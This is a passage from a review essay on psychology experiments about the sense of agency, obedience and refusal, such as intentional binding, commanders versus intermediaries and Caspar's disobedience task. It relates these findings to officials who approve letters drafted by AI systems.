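The first 2016 experiment included an active control condition, in which participants had a single key and no orders. This condition could have helped separate the effect of orders from the effect of having only one option. If estimates were longer under orders than in the active control, something besides having one option must have mattered. However, the article's planned comparisons were between the ordered and passive conditions, and between free choice and the active control. Estimates were shorter with free choice than in the active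 control (p = 0.007), as one would expect if having options strengthens the sense of agency, but free choices also had consequences for another person, while pressing the single key did not.

A better-controlled test would use a coin toss to decide which button participants had to press. They would have no more choice than under orders, but nobody would be telling them what to do. If their time estimates were as long as those given under orders, the "coercion effect" would not require obedience.

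Recent ratings also suggest that it matters who selects the action. Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of restricting ‘what’, ‘when’ and ‘how’ decisions on experienced agency*, asked people to imagine everyday situations, such as planning a holiday, in which either they or an institution made each decision. On a seven-point scale, rated agency was about 1.9 points lower when the institution decided what to do, 1.6 lower when it decided how and 1.4 lower when it decided when. But two of the four questions were directly about freedom of choice and restricted autonomy. Participants who had just read that an institution would decide could hardly have rated their freedom highly, so the size of these differences is unsurprising.

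On balance, these studies give fairly good evidence that people report less control when somebody else selects their action, and weaker evidence that their time estimates change. They give little evidence that authority adds much to either effect. This matters for the official with the AI's draft, who is under no order and has two working buttons, like a participant in the free-choice condition, but did not select the action that the draft proposes. Approving the draft should feel like choosing freely if the sense of control depends on the number of options, but more like following an order if it depends on who selected the action.

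### Almost everybody obeyed

None of these studies can show that a weaker sense of agency makes refusal less likely, because participants almost always did as they were told. In the online replication, only the key named in the order worked. In the second 2016 experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they would have disobeyed "if they could have", which suggests that refusing wasn't supposed to be an option. In the 2021 study, both buttons always worked, but people in the scanner disobeyed an average of only 1.4 of their 48 orders, and people outside it disobeyed 2.0.

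Participants also had little reason to refuse. They had agreed to the shocks and knew from experience that the shocks were tolerable. Agents were ordered to give one only about half the time, and earned five pence for each shock they gave on command.

The analyses left out most of the few people who resisted. In 2021 the researchers excluded a participant who had systematically pressed the opposite button in one run, and they removed the other disobeyed trials from the analysis of brain activity. In the military studies, two men withdrew when their turn came to give shocks, and another withdrew when he reached the ordered condition. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of what obeying feels like, but a study of refusal would need these people more than any others.

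Caspar and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2016 that their result suggests so many people can be coerced because orders weaken the link between an action and its outcome. The experiments don't support this explanation, because participants estimated the interval after they had already obeyed, and the people in the scanner whose estimates didn't change under orders still obeyed nearly every order. The military researchers were more careful, noting that they couldn't investigate whether a strong sense of agency helps people resist illegitimate orders because hardly anyone had disobeyed.

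## Giving orders and passing them on, from 2014

In most experiments on orders, researchers measure the sense of agency of the person who presses the button that does the harm. The official who approves an AI's draft letter neither chose the outcome nor sends the letter, so in some ways the official is more like a manager who signs off a plan or a clerk who passes on an instruction.

Since 2014, a few experiments have studied people who give orders or pass them on. Those who give orders generally say they are responsible for the result, but their time estimates show little sign that they feel more agency than a bystander does.

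### A leader, a follower and two tones

If you ask someone to open a window, you cause them to get up, and they cause the window to open. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, tested a very simple version of this. Two people sat side by side with one key each, one as leader and the other as follower. In the second of two experiments, each trial went like this:

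1. The leader pressed a key at a moment of their choosing.
2. A tone sounded 100 to 600 milliseconds later.
3. The follower pressed the other key as soon as they heard the tone.
4. A second tone sounded after another 100 to 600 milliseconds.
5. The screen showed which of the two people had to estimate the length of one of the three intervals.

The first experiment, with 28 people, ended at the follower's keypress. In both experiments, leaders judged the interval between the first tone and the follower's keypress to be shorter than followers did. The researchers took this as binding for the follower's action, as if the leader had some sense of agency over it. In the second experiment, with 23 people in the analysis, leaders and followers did not differ in their judgements of the interval between the follower's keypress and the second tone. The researchers concluded that neither showed binding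 for the second tone. Didion and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about commands given to a computer.

These conclusions depend on comparing leaders with followers, since nobody in the experiments only watched. The interval before the follower's keypress was the follower's own reaction time, which followers had to judge while hurrying to respond. In the first experiment, followers' estimates of this interval were the only ones that were not too short. The difference between leaders and followers may therefore come from unusually long estimates by followers, even if leaders felt no agency over the follower's action.

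The lack of a difference for the final tone is just as ambiguous. Leaders and followers could have given similar estimates because neither felt much agency over the tone, or because both did. Followers probably felt some, since they had just caused the tone by pressing a key.

Pfister and colleagues also point out that leaders, unlike followers, chose when to act, which alone could have strengthened the leaders' binding. They call their own remarks about chains of command "highly speculative".

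### Whether agency passes to the commander

The leaders in that study decided only when to press a key. In *Only giving orders?*, the 2018 study by Caspar and colleagues, commanders decided whether someone would get a painful shock. The researchers wanted to know whether the sense of agency people lose when following orders passes to the person giving them. They called this the "socially optimistic" hypothesis, because at least one person would still feel like the author of the harm. The pessimistic alternative was that both would feel little agency, the agent because she didn't choose and the commander because she didn't act.

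Women took part in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the ordered condition, the commander stood beside the agent and told her on each trial whether to give a shock, and both earned five cents for every shock. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided and the commander only watched. Both then estimated the time between the agent's keypress and a tone. These are the results for the 35 women in the analysis:

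| Position | Chose the action | Pressed the key | Interval estimate | Responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, free to choose | Yes | Yes | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, under orders | No | Yes | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | Yes | No | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, watching | No | No | 475 ms | Not reported |

Commanders gave almost the same time estimates when they decided what would happen as when they watched someone else decide. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about four to one over a difference like the one found in agents in 2016. By this measure, the agency that agents lost did not pass to the commander.

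However, commanders rated themselves about as responsible as agents who had chosen freely. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they ought to feel responsible and so report that they do. That may be true, but the commanders were also timing an interval that began with somebody else's keypress. If binding depends on a person's own movement, it would not measure any agency people feel over a decision that others carry out.

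The second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, dealt with part of this problem. Commanders now gave orders by pressing a key, which made an instruction appear on the agent's screen. They estimated the time from their keypress to the tone. In one condition, the agent had to follow the commander's instruction. In another, she had to follow an instruction the computer chose at random, which matched the commander's choice only half the time. In the last, she saw the commander's instruction but was free to ignore it.

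| Condition | Agent's responsibility rating | Commander's responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must follow the commander's choice | 37% | 90% |
| Agent must follow a random instruction | 36% | 64% |
| Agent may ignore the commander's choice | 83% | 42% |

The commanders' time estimates did not differ significantly between these conditions. But the interval they judged included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable, and they never gave the shock themselves in a comparable condition. The result therefore shows only that their estimates did not detectably change with their control over the agent, not that they had a weak sense of agency.

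The responsibility ratings fit the optimistic hypothesis much better. The two average ratings add up to 127 when the agent had to obey and 125 when she could do as she liked, so the commander's rating rose by about as much as the agent's fell. Participants rated each role separately, so the totals did not have to match. When the computer made the instruction random, the total dropped to 100. The commander no longer controlled the outcome and gave up some responsibility, but the agent took on none of it.

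Participants' behaviour is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, they ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 out of 60 against 29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer than they gave (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues suggest that agents in the second experiment hid behind the commander, because the victim couldn't see who had made the decision. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it's right, it could matter for approval, since a claimant who receives a letter usually can't tell how much of the decision the official made.

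### People who only relay the order

In a long chain of command, most people neither make the decision nor carry it out. Kilham and Mann had found that people who relayed orders obeyed more often than those who gave the shocks. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared relaying orders with giving them.

Participants pressed a "shock" or "no shock" button, which lit up a matching button on another box. Either a human assistant or a simple machine then pressed that button. As commanders, participants heard "you can decide" and chose which order to send. As intermediaries, they heard an order from the experimenter and had to pass it on to the human assistant. In both roles, they watched the agent and the victim's hand on live video and earned five cents for each shock.

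Forty people did the experiment in a brain scanner, and another 48 did it while researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes. Only the second group estimated time intervals. The researchers analysed the estimates of 28 people in that group, excluding those whose estimates did not track the true delays and those who had sent shocks almost never or almost always.

| Position | Responsibility, scanner group | Responsibility, electrode group |
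|---|---|---|
| Commander of a machine | 82% | 86% |
| Commander of a person | 81% | 76% |
| Intermediary | 56% | 56% |

Intermediaries clearly felt less responsible than commanders, but their time estimates were no different. As Caspar and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that both had a weak sense of agency or that both had a strong one, since nobody in the study gave the shock directly. In the later imaging study of cadets and civilians, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, however, people in the commander's role showed less binding when they were following orders themselves than when they decided freely. Both studies were small, so it remains unclear whether relaying an order changes time estimates.

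Intermediaries rated their responsibility at 56 percent, which is a little surprising because agents under orders in 2018 gave ratings of around 40 percent, even though they had pressed the button that delivered the shock. The comparison is loose because different people took part, but it doesn't support the idea that people always feel less responsible the further they are from the act. Perhaps some intermediaries felt responsible because they knew they could block an order. Ten people in each group did so at least some of the time, telling the agent not to give a shock that the experimenter had ordered.

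The researchers also used a brain scanner to measure how participants responded to the victim's pain. They found no difference between commanding and relaying, but with 23 people in this analysis, they could reliably detect only a large difference. They then compared these participants with people from an earlier study who had given the shocks themselves. People who had freely chosen to give a shock showed a stronger response in some brain regions than either commanders or intermediaries did.

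The evidence that commanders respond less to others' pain than people who act for themselves is fairly weak. Caspar and colleagues conclude that being further from the act reduces empathy. But when they compared the studies using a pattern of brain activity associated with seeing others in pain, only one of six comparisons was significant, between free agents and intermediaries.

In the electrode group, the response to a shock was stronger when participants commanded a machine than when they commanded a person (8.5 versus 5.1 microvolts on one measure). Their responsibility ratings were also higher. The researchers suggest that people can share responsibility with a human agent but not with a machine. A further study, which analysed 20 people, found that the response was also stronger when participants commanded a machine than when they relayed orders to it. If people can't share responsibility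 with a machine, an official who approves a letter for software to send might feel more responsible than one who gives the letter to a colleague to send. But the machine in these studies had no part in the decision, unlike an AI system that drafts the letter.

Commanders who sent more shocks tended to give longer time estimates (r = 0.44), which indicate a weaker sense of agency, and lower responsibility ratings (r = −0.39). Caspar and colleagues take this as a sign that a sense of agency encourages people to behave better.

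The correlations could easily have other explanations. As with Milgram's figures, participants gave their ratings afterwards, when those who had done more harm had more to excuse. In the second experiment of 2018, agents' estimates were about 28 milliseconds longer with a shock than without one. If shocks had the same effect here, sending more of them would have lengthened a person's average estimate, even if that person's sense of agency had been ordinary to begin with.

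### When somebody else could have acted

People may feel less agency even without a hierarchy. In *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues had participants take actions that led to more or less negative outcomes. Participants reported less agency over the outcomes when another person present could also have acted, although it was always obvious who had caused them. Their brains also responded less strongly to the outcomes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants monitored the outcomes less closely.

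A desire to share the blame doesn't seem to explain why another person's presence reduces people's sense of agency. If it did, the effect should be largest after the worst outcomes, but in a follow-up, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (2018), the other person's presence lowered ratings by a similar amount however many points participants had lost. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (2022) found that people claimed more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but this bias was no larger when they decided with others than when they decided alone. The 2018 follow-up proposes that the other person affects the sense of agency earlier, while people are still planning and carrying out the action.

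The review *Social Agency as a continuum* (2020) suggests that the same loss of agency may help explain why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. If so, adding a second reviewer to check an AI's drafts could make each reviewer feel less in control and perhaps less inclined to step in. This is conjecture, and a second reviewer might still catch mistakes the first missed.

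### The approver's place in the chain

None of these positions matches approval exactly, but one condition in the second experiment of 2018 comes close. In that condition, agents saw the commander's instruction but knew they could ignore it and press either of two working keys. Their time estimates averaged 372 milliseconds, compared with 413 when they had to obey, and they rated their responsibility at 83 percent, compared with 37. Their time estimates in this condition did not differ significantly overall between trials where they followed the instruction and trials where they went against it.

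This suggests that a proposal on a screen need not affect people the way an order does, provided they really can reject it. The experiment can't rule out a smaller effect on their sense of agency, because it had no condition in which agents chose without seeing any instruction. The agents also knew exactly what each key would do to the victim, whereas the official often depends on the AI system for an account of the case and may be free to reject the draft without knowing why they should.

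The comparison changes if the official sets the goal. An official who decides that a claimant is ineligible and then asks the system to prepare the letter is more like the commander of a machine, and would probably accept most of the responsibility, whatever their time estimates showed.

An official who sees only the finished draft is closer to an intermediary. The agency might have been able to reduce the payments or ask the claimant for a missing document, but an official whose screen doesn't show those options can only pass the decision on or hold it up. The intermediaries' ratings suggest that people in this position feel some responsibility for the result, but less than if they had made the decision themselves.

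Commanders' responsibility ratings fell from 90 to 42 percent when agents could ignore their orders. Officials might similarly feel less responsible if a manager regularly overturned their rejections. That would be reasonable, because the letter would go out even after they pressed "reject".

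## Doubts about what the time estimates show, 2009 to 2026

In the studies of commanders, responsibility ratings depended on who had made the decision, while time estimates hardly changed. Commanders may say they are responsible without feeling much agency, or time estimates may measure something other than the sense of agency. Since 2009, several researchers have argued that two events seem closer together in time when people believe that one caused the other, or know when to expect them, and that intention has little effect.

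Almost nobody in this dispute denies that people judge the gap between their own keypress and a tone to be shorter than the gap between two events they only observe. But people who press a key, unlike observers, also intend to press it, feel the finger move, know when the press is coming and believe it causes the tone. In their experiments, critics try to remove the intention and leave the rest in place.

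### Causes without intentions

Buehner and Humphreys (2009), in *Causal binding of actions to their effects*, asked people to anticipate when a stimulus would appear. Participants caused some of the stimuli but not others, which were just as predictable and came after the same interval. They responded as if less time had passed before the stimuli they had caused, so predictability alone could not explain the effect.

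People meant to cause the stimuli they caused, so this comparison could not separate causation from intention. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defend the traditional view but cite two results against it. Intentional actions that did not cause the second event produced no binding, and a mechanical cause without intention did.

A 2012 study by Buehner tested a mechanical cause by asking people to predict when a light would flash. Either they pressed a button to trigger the flash, a separate machine pressed the button, or another light came on first. In the first experiment, with 46 people, predictions were on average 6 milliseconds late after the other light, 27 early after the person's own press and 36 early after the machine's. The two kinds of press did not differ significantly. Participants had to switch the machine on, which might have given them some sense of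 having acted. Buehner therefore added a similar starting step to the other conditions in a second experiment, and got much the same result. But the task measured when people expected a flash, which may not be the same as how long an interval felt.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation that does not require intention. When people judge that one event caused another, they perceive the interval between the two events as close to the interval they expect. This can make the interval seem shorter or longer, which might explain why, in the 2002 experiment, a voluntary keypress seemed closer to its tone while a magnetically triggered twitch seemed further away.

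By a rough calculation from their errors on single events, participants should have perceived the tone 259 milliseconds after the keypress (250 + 15 − 6) but only 182 after the twitch (250 + 15 − 83). When the events were paired, the perceived gaps were 198 milliseconds after the keypress and 240 after the twitch. The long gap shrank and the short one grew, as the model predicts if people expected a gap somewhere in between. The fit is imperfect because no single expected gap, averaged with the sensed ones, gives both results. People would have had to expect at most 198 milliseconds after a keypress and at least 240 after a twitch. With nine participants, that discrepancy could be noise. If the model is right, the twitch result, which had seemed to show that binding needs an intention, may show only that people notice a twitch late.

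### A button pressed by a virtual hand

In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) removed the participant's action from two of three conditions. Participants saw a virtual hand and a button through a virtual-reality headset. In the active condition, the virtual hand copied their own movements as they pressed the button. In the "fake" condition, they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it. In the third condition, the button went down by itself. A tone followed every press, and participants estimated the delay.

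The fake condition was the crucial control, because participants saw the hand press the button and felt a vibration on their finger without having intended or done anything. They showed as much binding as when they pressed the button themselves, and more than when the button moved by itself. A follow-up confirmed that people felt more agency in the active condition than in the fake one, according to *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a post by co-author Anil Seth on the blog NeuroBanter. This difference in felt agency did not show up in the time estimates.

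Wiesing and Zimmermann tried three times to reproduce this result, with 26 people each time, and failed. In all three experiments, people judged the interval to be shorter when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched the virtual hand press it. The last experiment copied the original closely, even replaying each participant's own recorded movements in the fake condition. The data didn't support the researchers' suspicion that people's tendency to give middling estimates had hidden the difference in 2019. They now suggest that the original hand tracking may have been too imprecise.

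This is the strongest recent evidence for the traditional view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of intention. People in the fake condition also did not feel their own hand move and did not decide when the press would come. Either difference could have lengthened their estimates.

### When somebody else moves the finger

A better control keeps the movement and removes only the intention. Many experiments had compared voluntary presses with ones in which a person or device moved the participant's finger, but participants usually couldn't predict when their finger would be moved. In 2019 Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort made the two kinds of movement equally predictable and, using the clock method, found no difference in the time estimates.

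*No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023) describes that study and applies the same idea to interval estimates. (Kong later distinguished agency over decisions from agency over actions and outcomes.) Each trial began with a cross on a screen. After it vanished, participants pressed a key when they liked, the experimenter pushed their finger down after a similar pause, or participants only observed a first event. The second event, a tone in one experiment and a virtual light bulb switching on in the other, followed 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds later.

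The table gives the average estimates from these experiments and from Wiesing and Zimmermann's.

| Experiment | People | Own press | Press without intention | No hand involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 26 | 271 ms | 335 ms (virtual hand) | 308 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 26 | 315 ms | 351 ms (virtual hand) | 346 ms |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 26 | 378 ms | 410 ms (virtual hand) | 411 ms |
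| Kong and colleagues, tone | 43 | 287 ms | 303 ms (pushed finger) | 336 ms |
| Kong and colleagues, light | 43 | 245 ms | 238 ms (pushed finger) | 274 ms |

In the light experiment, a Bayesian analysis favoured, by about seven to one, no difference between pressing and being pushed. The same analysis was inconclusive in the tone experiment. Kong and colleagues conclude that intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding, and that it comes from predicting events and combining information from the senses.

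All five experiments would make sense if the interval shortens because people feel a finger move at an expected moment. The pushed finger provided that feeling, but the virtual hand did not. The original 2019 result doesn't fit this explanation, because those participants showed full binding without moving.

The finger experiments rule out a large effect of intention better than a small one. The analysis assumed that a real effect could be as large as 122.5 milliseconds, the largest found in an earlier study. If the expected effects were smaller than about 57 milliseconds, even the light experiment would be inconclusive. Most of the differences between free and ordered actions are smaller than that. The online replication found a difference of 21 milliseconds, close to the 17-millisecond difference between pushed and voluntary presses in the tone experiment.

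Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, raise another objection, that virtual reality may have deprived participants in the light experiment of the sensory information that binding needs. In a similar task with two groups of 35 people, they found no binding when the avatar's hands stayed still. When the hands moved with the participant's own, binding appeared, but only at the shortest delay of 200 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds, participants compressed the interval more when the experimenter pressed their finger. These results give the objection some support, though it doesn't apply to the tone experiment, which didn't use virtual reality. If binding depends this much on the delay and the display, researchers can't safely treat its absence as a sign that people lack a feeling of agency.

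### Ratings and time estimates often disagree

In both of Mariano and colleagues' experiments, people gave much higher ratings for having caused the light when they pressed the button themselves, whatever the delay and whether or not the avatar moved. The researchers collected a rating and a time estimate on every trial, then tested whether people's average ratings correlated with their average time estimates. Only one of the 12 correlations was significant, for voluntary presses at the shortest delay with the moving avatar.

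Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested 78 people. Participants pressed a key to produce a tone, or heard the computer produce two tones, then held down the space bar for as long as the interval had seemed to last. They also rated how confident they were that their keypresses had produced the tones. Binding was strong, but people who showed more of it did not give reliably higher ratings, with correlations of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays. Unreliable measurement of binding is unlikely to explain these weak correlations, because a person's binding at one delay correlated with their binding at the others at 0.41 to 0.72.

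The researchers also used another indirect measure of agency, how much quieter people judged a tone to be when they had caused it. This did not correlate reliably with binding or the ratings either, so the problem may be broader than a mismatch between what people feel and what they say.

There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this. Participants could easily tell that their keypresses caused the tones, so their ratings may have reflected their willingness to say "very much" more than their experience. A correlation between people is also different from a change within one person. Someone who usually gives high ratings might still lower them, and show less binding, when a machine takes over.

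*Revisiting the link between body and agency*, a study of virtual hands, came closer to testing such changes. Binding was stronger when a virtual object on the screen moved with the participant's hand than when it didn't. But people whose binding changed more did not report a larger change in agency on a questionnaire. With 30 participants, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* also found no correlation between binding and scores on a questionnaire about general sense of agency, in a sample of about 80 people with and without depression.

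Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people press virtual buttons alone, with another person or with a computer. When they shared control, the cursor moved to the average of the two partners' positions. Binding was about the same in all three conditions, but in the human pairs, participants who reported more agency also showed more binding and seemed to lead the movement more. The researchers suggest that those who led could better predict what the cursor would do. This would explain why binding sometimes correlates with reported agency, since people who control a movement can usually also predict it.

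### Free choices that a magician has arranged

Magicians can make a spectator take a particular card while the spectator believes the choice was free. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) uses this technique, called forcing, to argue that binding leaves out part of the sense of agency. Binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, while a forced card raises the question of why people experience a choice as their own.

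Suppose a spectator picks a card by pressing a button, and a tone follows. Pressing the button causes the tone whether the choice was free or forced, so binding might be normal in both cases. A researcher would have to ask the spectator whether they felt that the choice was their own.

Toida's argument is theoretical, and the evidence on whether choice affects binding is mixed. Toida cites a 2019 study by Schwarz and others in which having a choice changed people's ratings of agency but not their binding. The earlier study by Barlas and Obhi found more binding with more options, but the result was weak.

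Forcing also shows that ratings can be wrong, because spectators can sincerely say they chose freely when they didn't. Unlike these spectators, an official who approves an AI's draft knows where it came from. But a system that only decided which parts of a claimant's file to show would be more like the magician. The official might then write the letter unaided, feel entirely responsible for the decision, and not notice how much the selection of facts had shaped it.

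### What can be said for the measure

Meta-analyses provide some support for binding as a measure, but less than they appear to. According to Kong and colleagues, Tanaka and colleagues' review found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline, as would be expected if several factors contribute to binding and each baseline removes different ones. Woolford and Suzuki cite another meta-analysis, which found that people who follow a partner's lead often have a weaker sense of agency on both ratings and indirect measures. This is better evidence that binding and reported agency can change together, but followers are also reacting to someone else, so they may find it harder to predict when they will act.

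Defenders also cite evidence from patients. Mariano and colleagues note that binding is typically abnormal in people with schizophrenia who feel that something else controls their actions. But Dewey and Knoblich report that some of these studies found more binding than normal in people with schizophrenia. If binding measured the strength of the sense of agency, one might expect less of it in people who feel controlled from outside. Researchers in that area attribute the increase to patients linking actions to outcomes too readily, but if so, a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a healthy sense of agency.

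Another defence is that feeling and judgement are separate processes, so binding and ratings need not correlate strongly. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* tested this by comparing people's responses after different runs of trials. Binding grew stronger as people repeatedly experienced an action producing its outcome, while their conscious predictions of the outcome followed a different pattern. The researchers took this as evidence for two systems. The result is useful because separate systems would produce a specific pattern, not just a lack of correlation. But predicting a tone is different from judging that you caused it, and learning to associate two events need not involve a feeling of agency.

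The separate-process view also makes the measure hard to test. When binding and ratings agreed in the autopilot experiment, the researchers took this as support for using time estimates. If disagreement also counts as support, because feeling and judgement can differ, then no comparison with ratings could show that binding fails to measure the feeling. Defenders of the measure need another sign of the feeling to compare binding with, but people can barely report the feeling itself.

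The most persuasive defence is that even if binding depends on causal belief, it may still partly reflect agency, because believing that *I* caused an outcome is a large part of feeling agency over it. Desantis and others found stronger binding when participants thought that they, and not a partner, would cause the tone. This suggests that binding is affected by belief about who caused the tone, as well as by belief that something did.

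That defence has a limit, because a machine's press also led people to expect a flash sooner. Researchers therefore can't infer agency from binding alone. A difference in binding between two conditions is more informative, provided the conditions are alike in movement, predictability and everything else that could affect time judgements. Suzuki and colleagues similarly ask researchers to show an effect beyond what causal binding would produce.

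### What remains of the findings on automation and orders

By that standard, the autopilot experiment's comparison with full automation is weak, because participants did not press a key at that level. Any comparison between people who press a key and people who watch a computer has the same problem. Comparisons among the three lower levels of automation provide better evidence, because all three ended in the same keypress.

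Causal belief could explain quite well why estimates rose across those three levels. A participant who chose the heading, set it and engaged it had done more to avoid the collision than one who only engaged it, and presumably knew this. If the estimates reflected only this belief, people had correctly noticed that the machine did more of the work. That would still be relevant to the sense of agency, but closer to an accurate judgement than to the loss of a separate inner feeling.

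The findings on orders are harder to explain by causal belief alone, because the key caused the tone just as reliably when participants obeyed as when they chose. Participants might have seen the experimenter as a second cause of the tone and so seen their own part as smaller. That explanation would still link the time estimates to agency, but nobody measured whether participants believed this in the original experiments.

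Differences in attention could explain many of the results equally well. People who are free to choose must decide on each trial, while people under orders must listen to an instruction and remember it, and either task could affect how closely they attend to the interval. In 2016, when the differences were large, only the ordered condition included spoken instructions on each trial. In the 2021 imaging study, a recorded voice spoke on free trials too, and the difference was small or absent. The studies differed in too many other ways to show that listening was responsible, but a replication could easily test this by having the same voice speak in both conditions.

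The criticism more seriously weakens Caspar and colleagues' suggestion that obeying an order feels like having somebody else move your finger, which they based on similar time estimates in the two cases. If a pushed finger can produce as much binding as a voluntary press, it isn't a reliable zero point for agency. The similarity might also depend on whether participants in the 2016 study could tell when the push was coming.

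Ratings fell in both lines of research, and none of these objections to binding affects them. Participants could see what the experiment was varying, which may have influenced their ratings. But ratings didn't always fall when a machine did more, since people in the tracking task reported more control when the computer helped them.

The evidence that orders reduce people's immediate feeling of agency, as well as changing what they report, is much weaker than the 2016 paper suggests. It depends on a disputed measure, and the differences were often small.

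### Effects that arrive days later

Binding can't be used to measure agency over most official decisions, because researchers have found it only at delays of up to a few seconds. Humphreys and Buehner (2009), in *Magnitude estimation reveals temporal binding at super-second intervals*, found it at delays of more than a second. How far it extends depends partly on the method. Kong and colleagues note that binding tends to grow with the delay when people estimate intervals, but shrinks when they read a clock.

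In *When the brain says "No!"*, a study of action under orders, Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024) cite earlier work suggesting that changes in the sense of agency no longer affect time estimates when the consequence comes more than about four seconds after the action. They needed longer delays to separate the brain's response to pressing a button from its response to a victim's pain, so they measured binding in a different part of the experiment.

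When a benefits official presses "approve", the claimant's payments stop a week later. Asking the official to estimate that interval would mostly test their memory and their knowledge of the payment schedule. A researcher could instead have the computer play a tone half a second after each press, then compare the official's estimates for drafts they approved with those for letters they wrote themselves. This would be practical because the method needs many trials and the official handles many cases. But it would measure the link between the press and the tone, which an official could feel strongly while feeling almost nothing about the claimant's lost income.

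Binding also does not measure what happens before the press, including the agency over a decision that Kong describes. An official who reads a draft, doubts it and decides to let it through has done the important part before pressing the button. If the official instead decides to leave the draft unapproved and look for more evidence, there may be no press, and so no interval to estimate.

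## Experiments in which people could refuse, from 2020

To test whether a weaker sense of agency makes refusal less likely, researchers need participants who sometimes refuse. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) counted only 27 people who had disobeyed among about 800 tested in earlier studies. Of these, 21 had refused to give shocks, three had always pressed the opposite button and three had given shocks against orders. Caspar therefore designed a task to produce more prosocial disobedience, or refusal to follow an order to harm another person.

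In most experiments with this task, people who said they felt more responsible refused somewhat more often. The results for time estimates are inconsistent. None of the experiments showed that changing people's sense of agency changed how often they refused.

### How to get people to disobey

Many of Milgram's participants refused, but each could refuse only once because that ended the session, and brain recordings need many trials from each participant. Milgram's shocks were also fake, so nobody can be sure what his participants believed. Later experiments solved both problems, but their participants no longer refused. They had volunteered to help with research, and some told Caspar that they didn't mind following orders in one half of the session because they could do as they liked in the other.

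In the new task, two volunteers decide who will start as the agent and who as the victim, and they swap halfway through. The shocks are real and mildly painful. The experimenter sits in another room, because Milgram had found more disobedience when the experimenter was absent. The agent hears recorded orders through headphones. Of the 96 orders, 64 are to give a shock and 32 are not to. Caspar assumed people would be more willing to refuse if they heard the harmful order more often.

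Caspar tested six versions of the experiment with about 30 people each. They differed in whether agents heard a reason for the orders, whether they earned five cents per shock and whether they had a block of free choices. Of the 179 participants, 108 said they had deliberately disobeyed. People refused 20 percent of the orders to shock when they had heard a reason and 43 percent when they hadn't. They refused 25 percent when shocks earned money and 45 percent when they didn't.

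The method involved some deception, although Caspar calls it "entirely transparent". Participants were given a cover story about muscle activity, supported by electrodes on their fingers, and the orders only sounded live. But participants had felt the shocks themselves, so they had much less reason than Milgram's participants to doubt that they were hurting someone.

Giving people a reason to obey or paying them a few cents roughly halved the rate of refusal, though neither is obviously connected to how much agency people feel. The 70 people who said they had not deliberately disobeyed also gave ordinary explanations. They mentioned helping science and respecting authority 31 times each, and 17 people thought the shocks were too mild to matter. The second agent in each pair also tended to behave like the first (r = 0.51), so people's refusals depended partly on how their partner had just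 treated them.

Participants who felt more responsible during the task refused more often, with a correlation of 0.30. Responsibility ratings therefore account for about 9 percent of the variation in refusals, without adjusting for other differences between participants.

### Young Rwandans

Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, used the method with 144 students from Rwandan families, all born after the 1994 genocide. Half took part in Rwanda, and the other half lived in Belgium and took part there. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The students in Rwanda refused 3.7 percent of the orders to give a shock, and those in Belgium refused 36.3 percent.

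In the original study, students refused more often if their brains responded more strongly to another person's pain, and also if they felt more responsible. In the introduction to their 2024 imaging paper, Tricoche and colleagues first write, incorrectly, that people with a weaker response to pain and a weaker feeling of responsibility were more likely to disobey. Later in the same introduction, they correctly write that a weaker response to pain went with less disobedience.

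Students who refused every order saw no shocks during the task, so the researchers measured responses to pain using recordings from an extra block at the end, in which a computer gave the shocks. The result therefore concerns how strongly people respond to pain when they only watch it, and doesn't show that obeying had dulled anyone's response.

Responsibility ratings predicted refusal about as well as they had in 2021, with a correlation of 0.27. Time estimates did not predict refusal, but this means little, because the researchers had to discard the estimates of 78 of the 144 students, whose answers did not rise reliably with the true delays.

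The students in Belgium refused about ten times as often as those in Rwanda, yet the two groups rated their responsibility about equally. Their time estimates also did not differ when they obeyed an order to shock. Neither measure reflected whatever made one group so much more willing to refuse. The students in Rwanda scored higher on deference to authority, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, nearly all the participants in Rwanda were men.

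### Refusing inside a scanner

When Tricoche and colleagues first tried the task in a hospital scanner, nobody disobeyed. Participants said they had not dared to disobey in a hospital. The researchers therefore told participants in the main study that they were not obliged to follow the instructions and that "ultimately it is your decision".

The behavioural analysis covered 56 civilians, who did not swap roles. The victim worked for the researchers, who had secretly lowered the current until it made the hand twitch without hurting. Participants heard 80 orders to shock and 40 orders not to, and earned five cents for each shock. They did this twice, once while estimating time intervals and once while rating the victim's pain.

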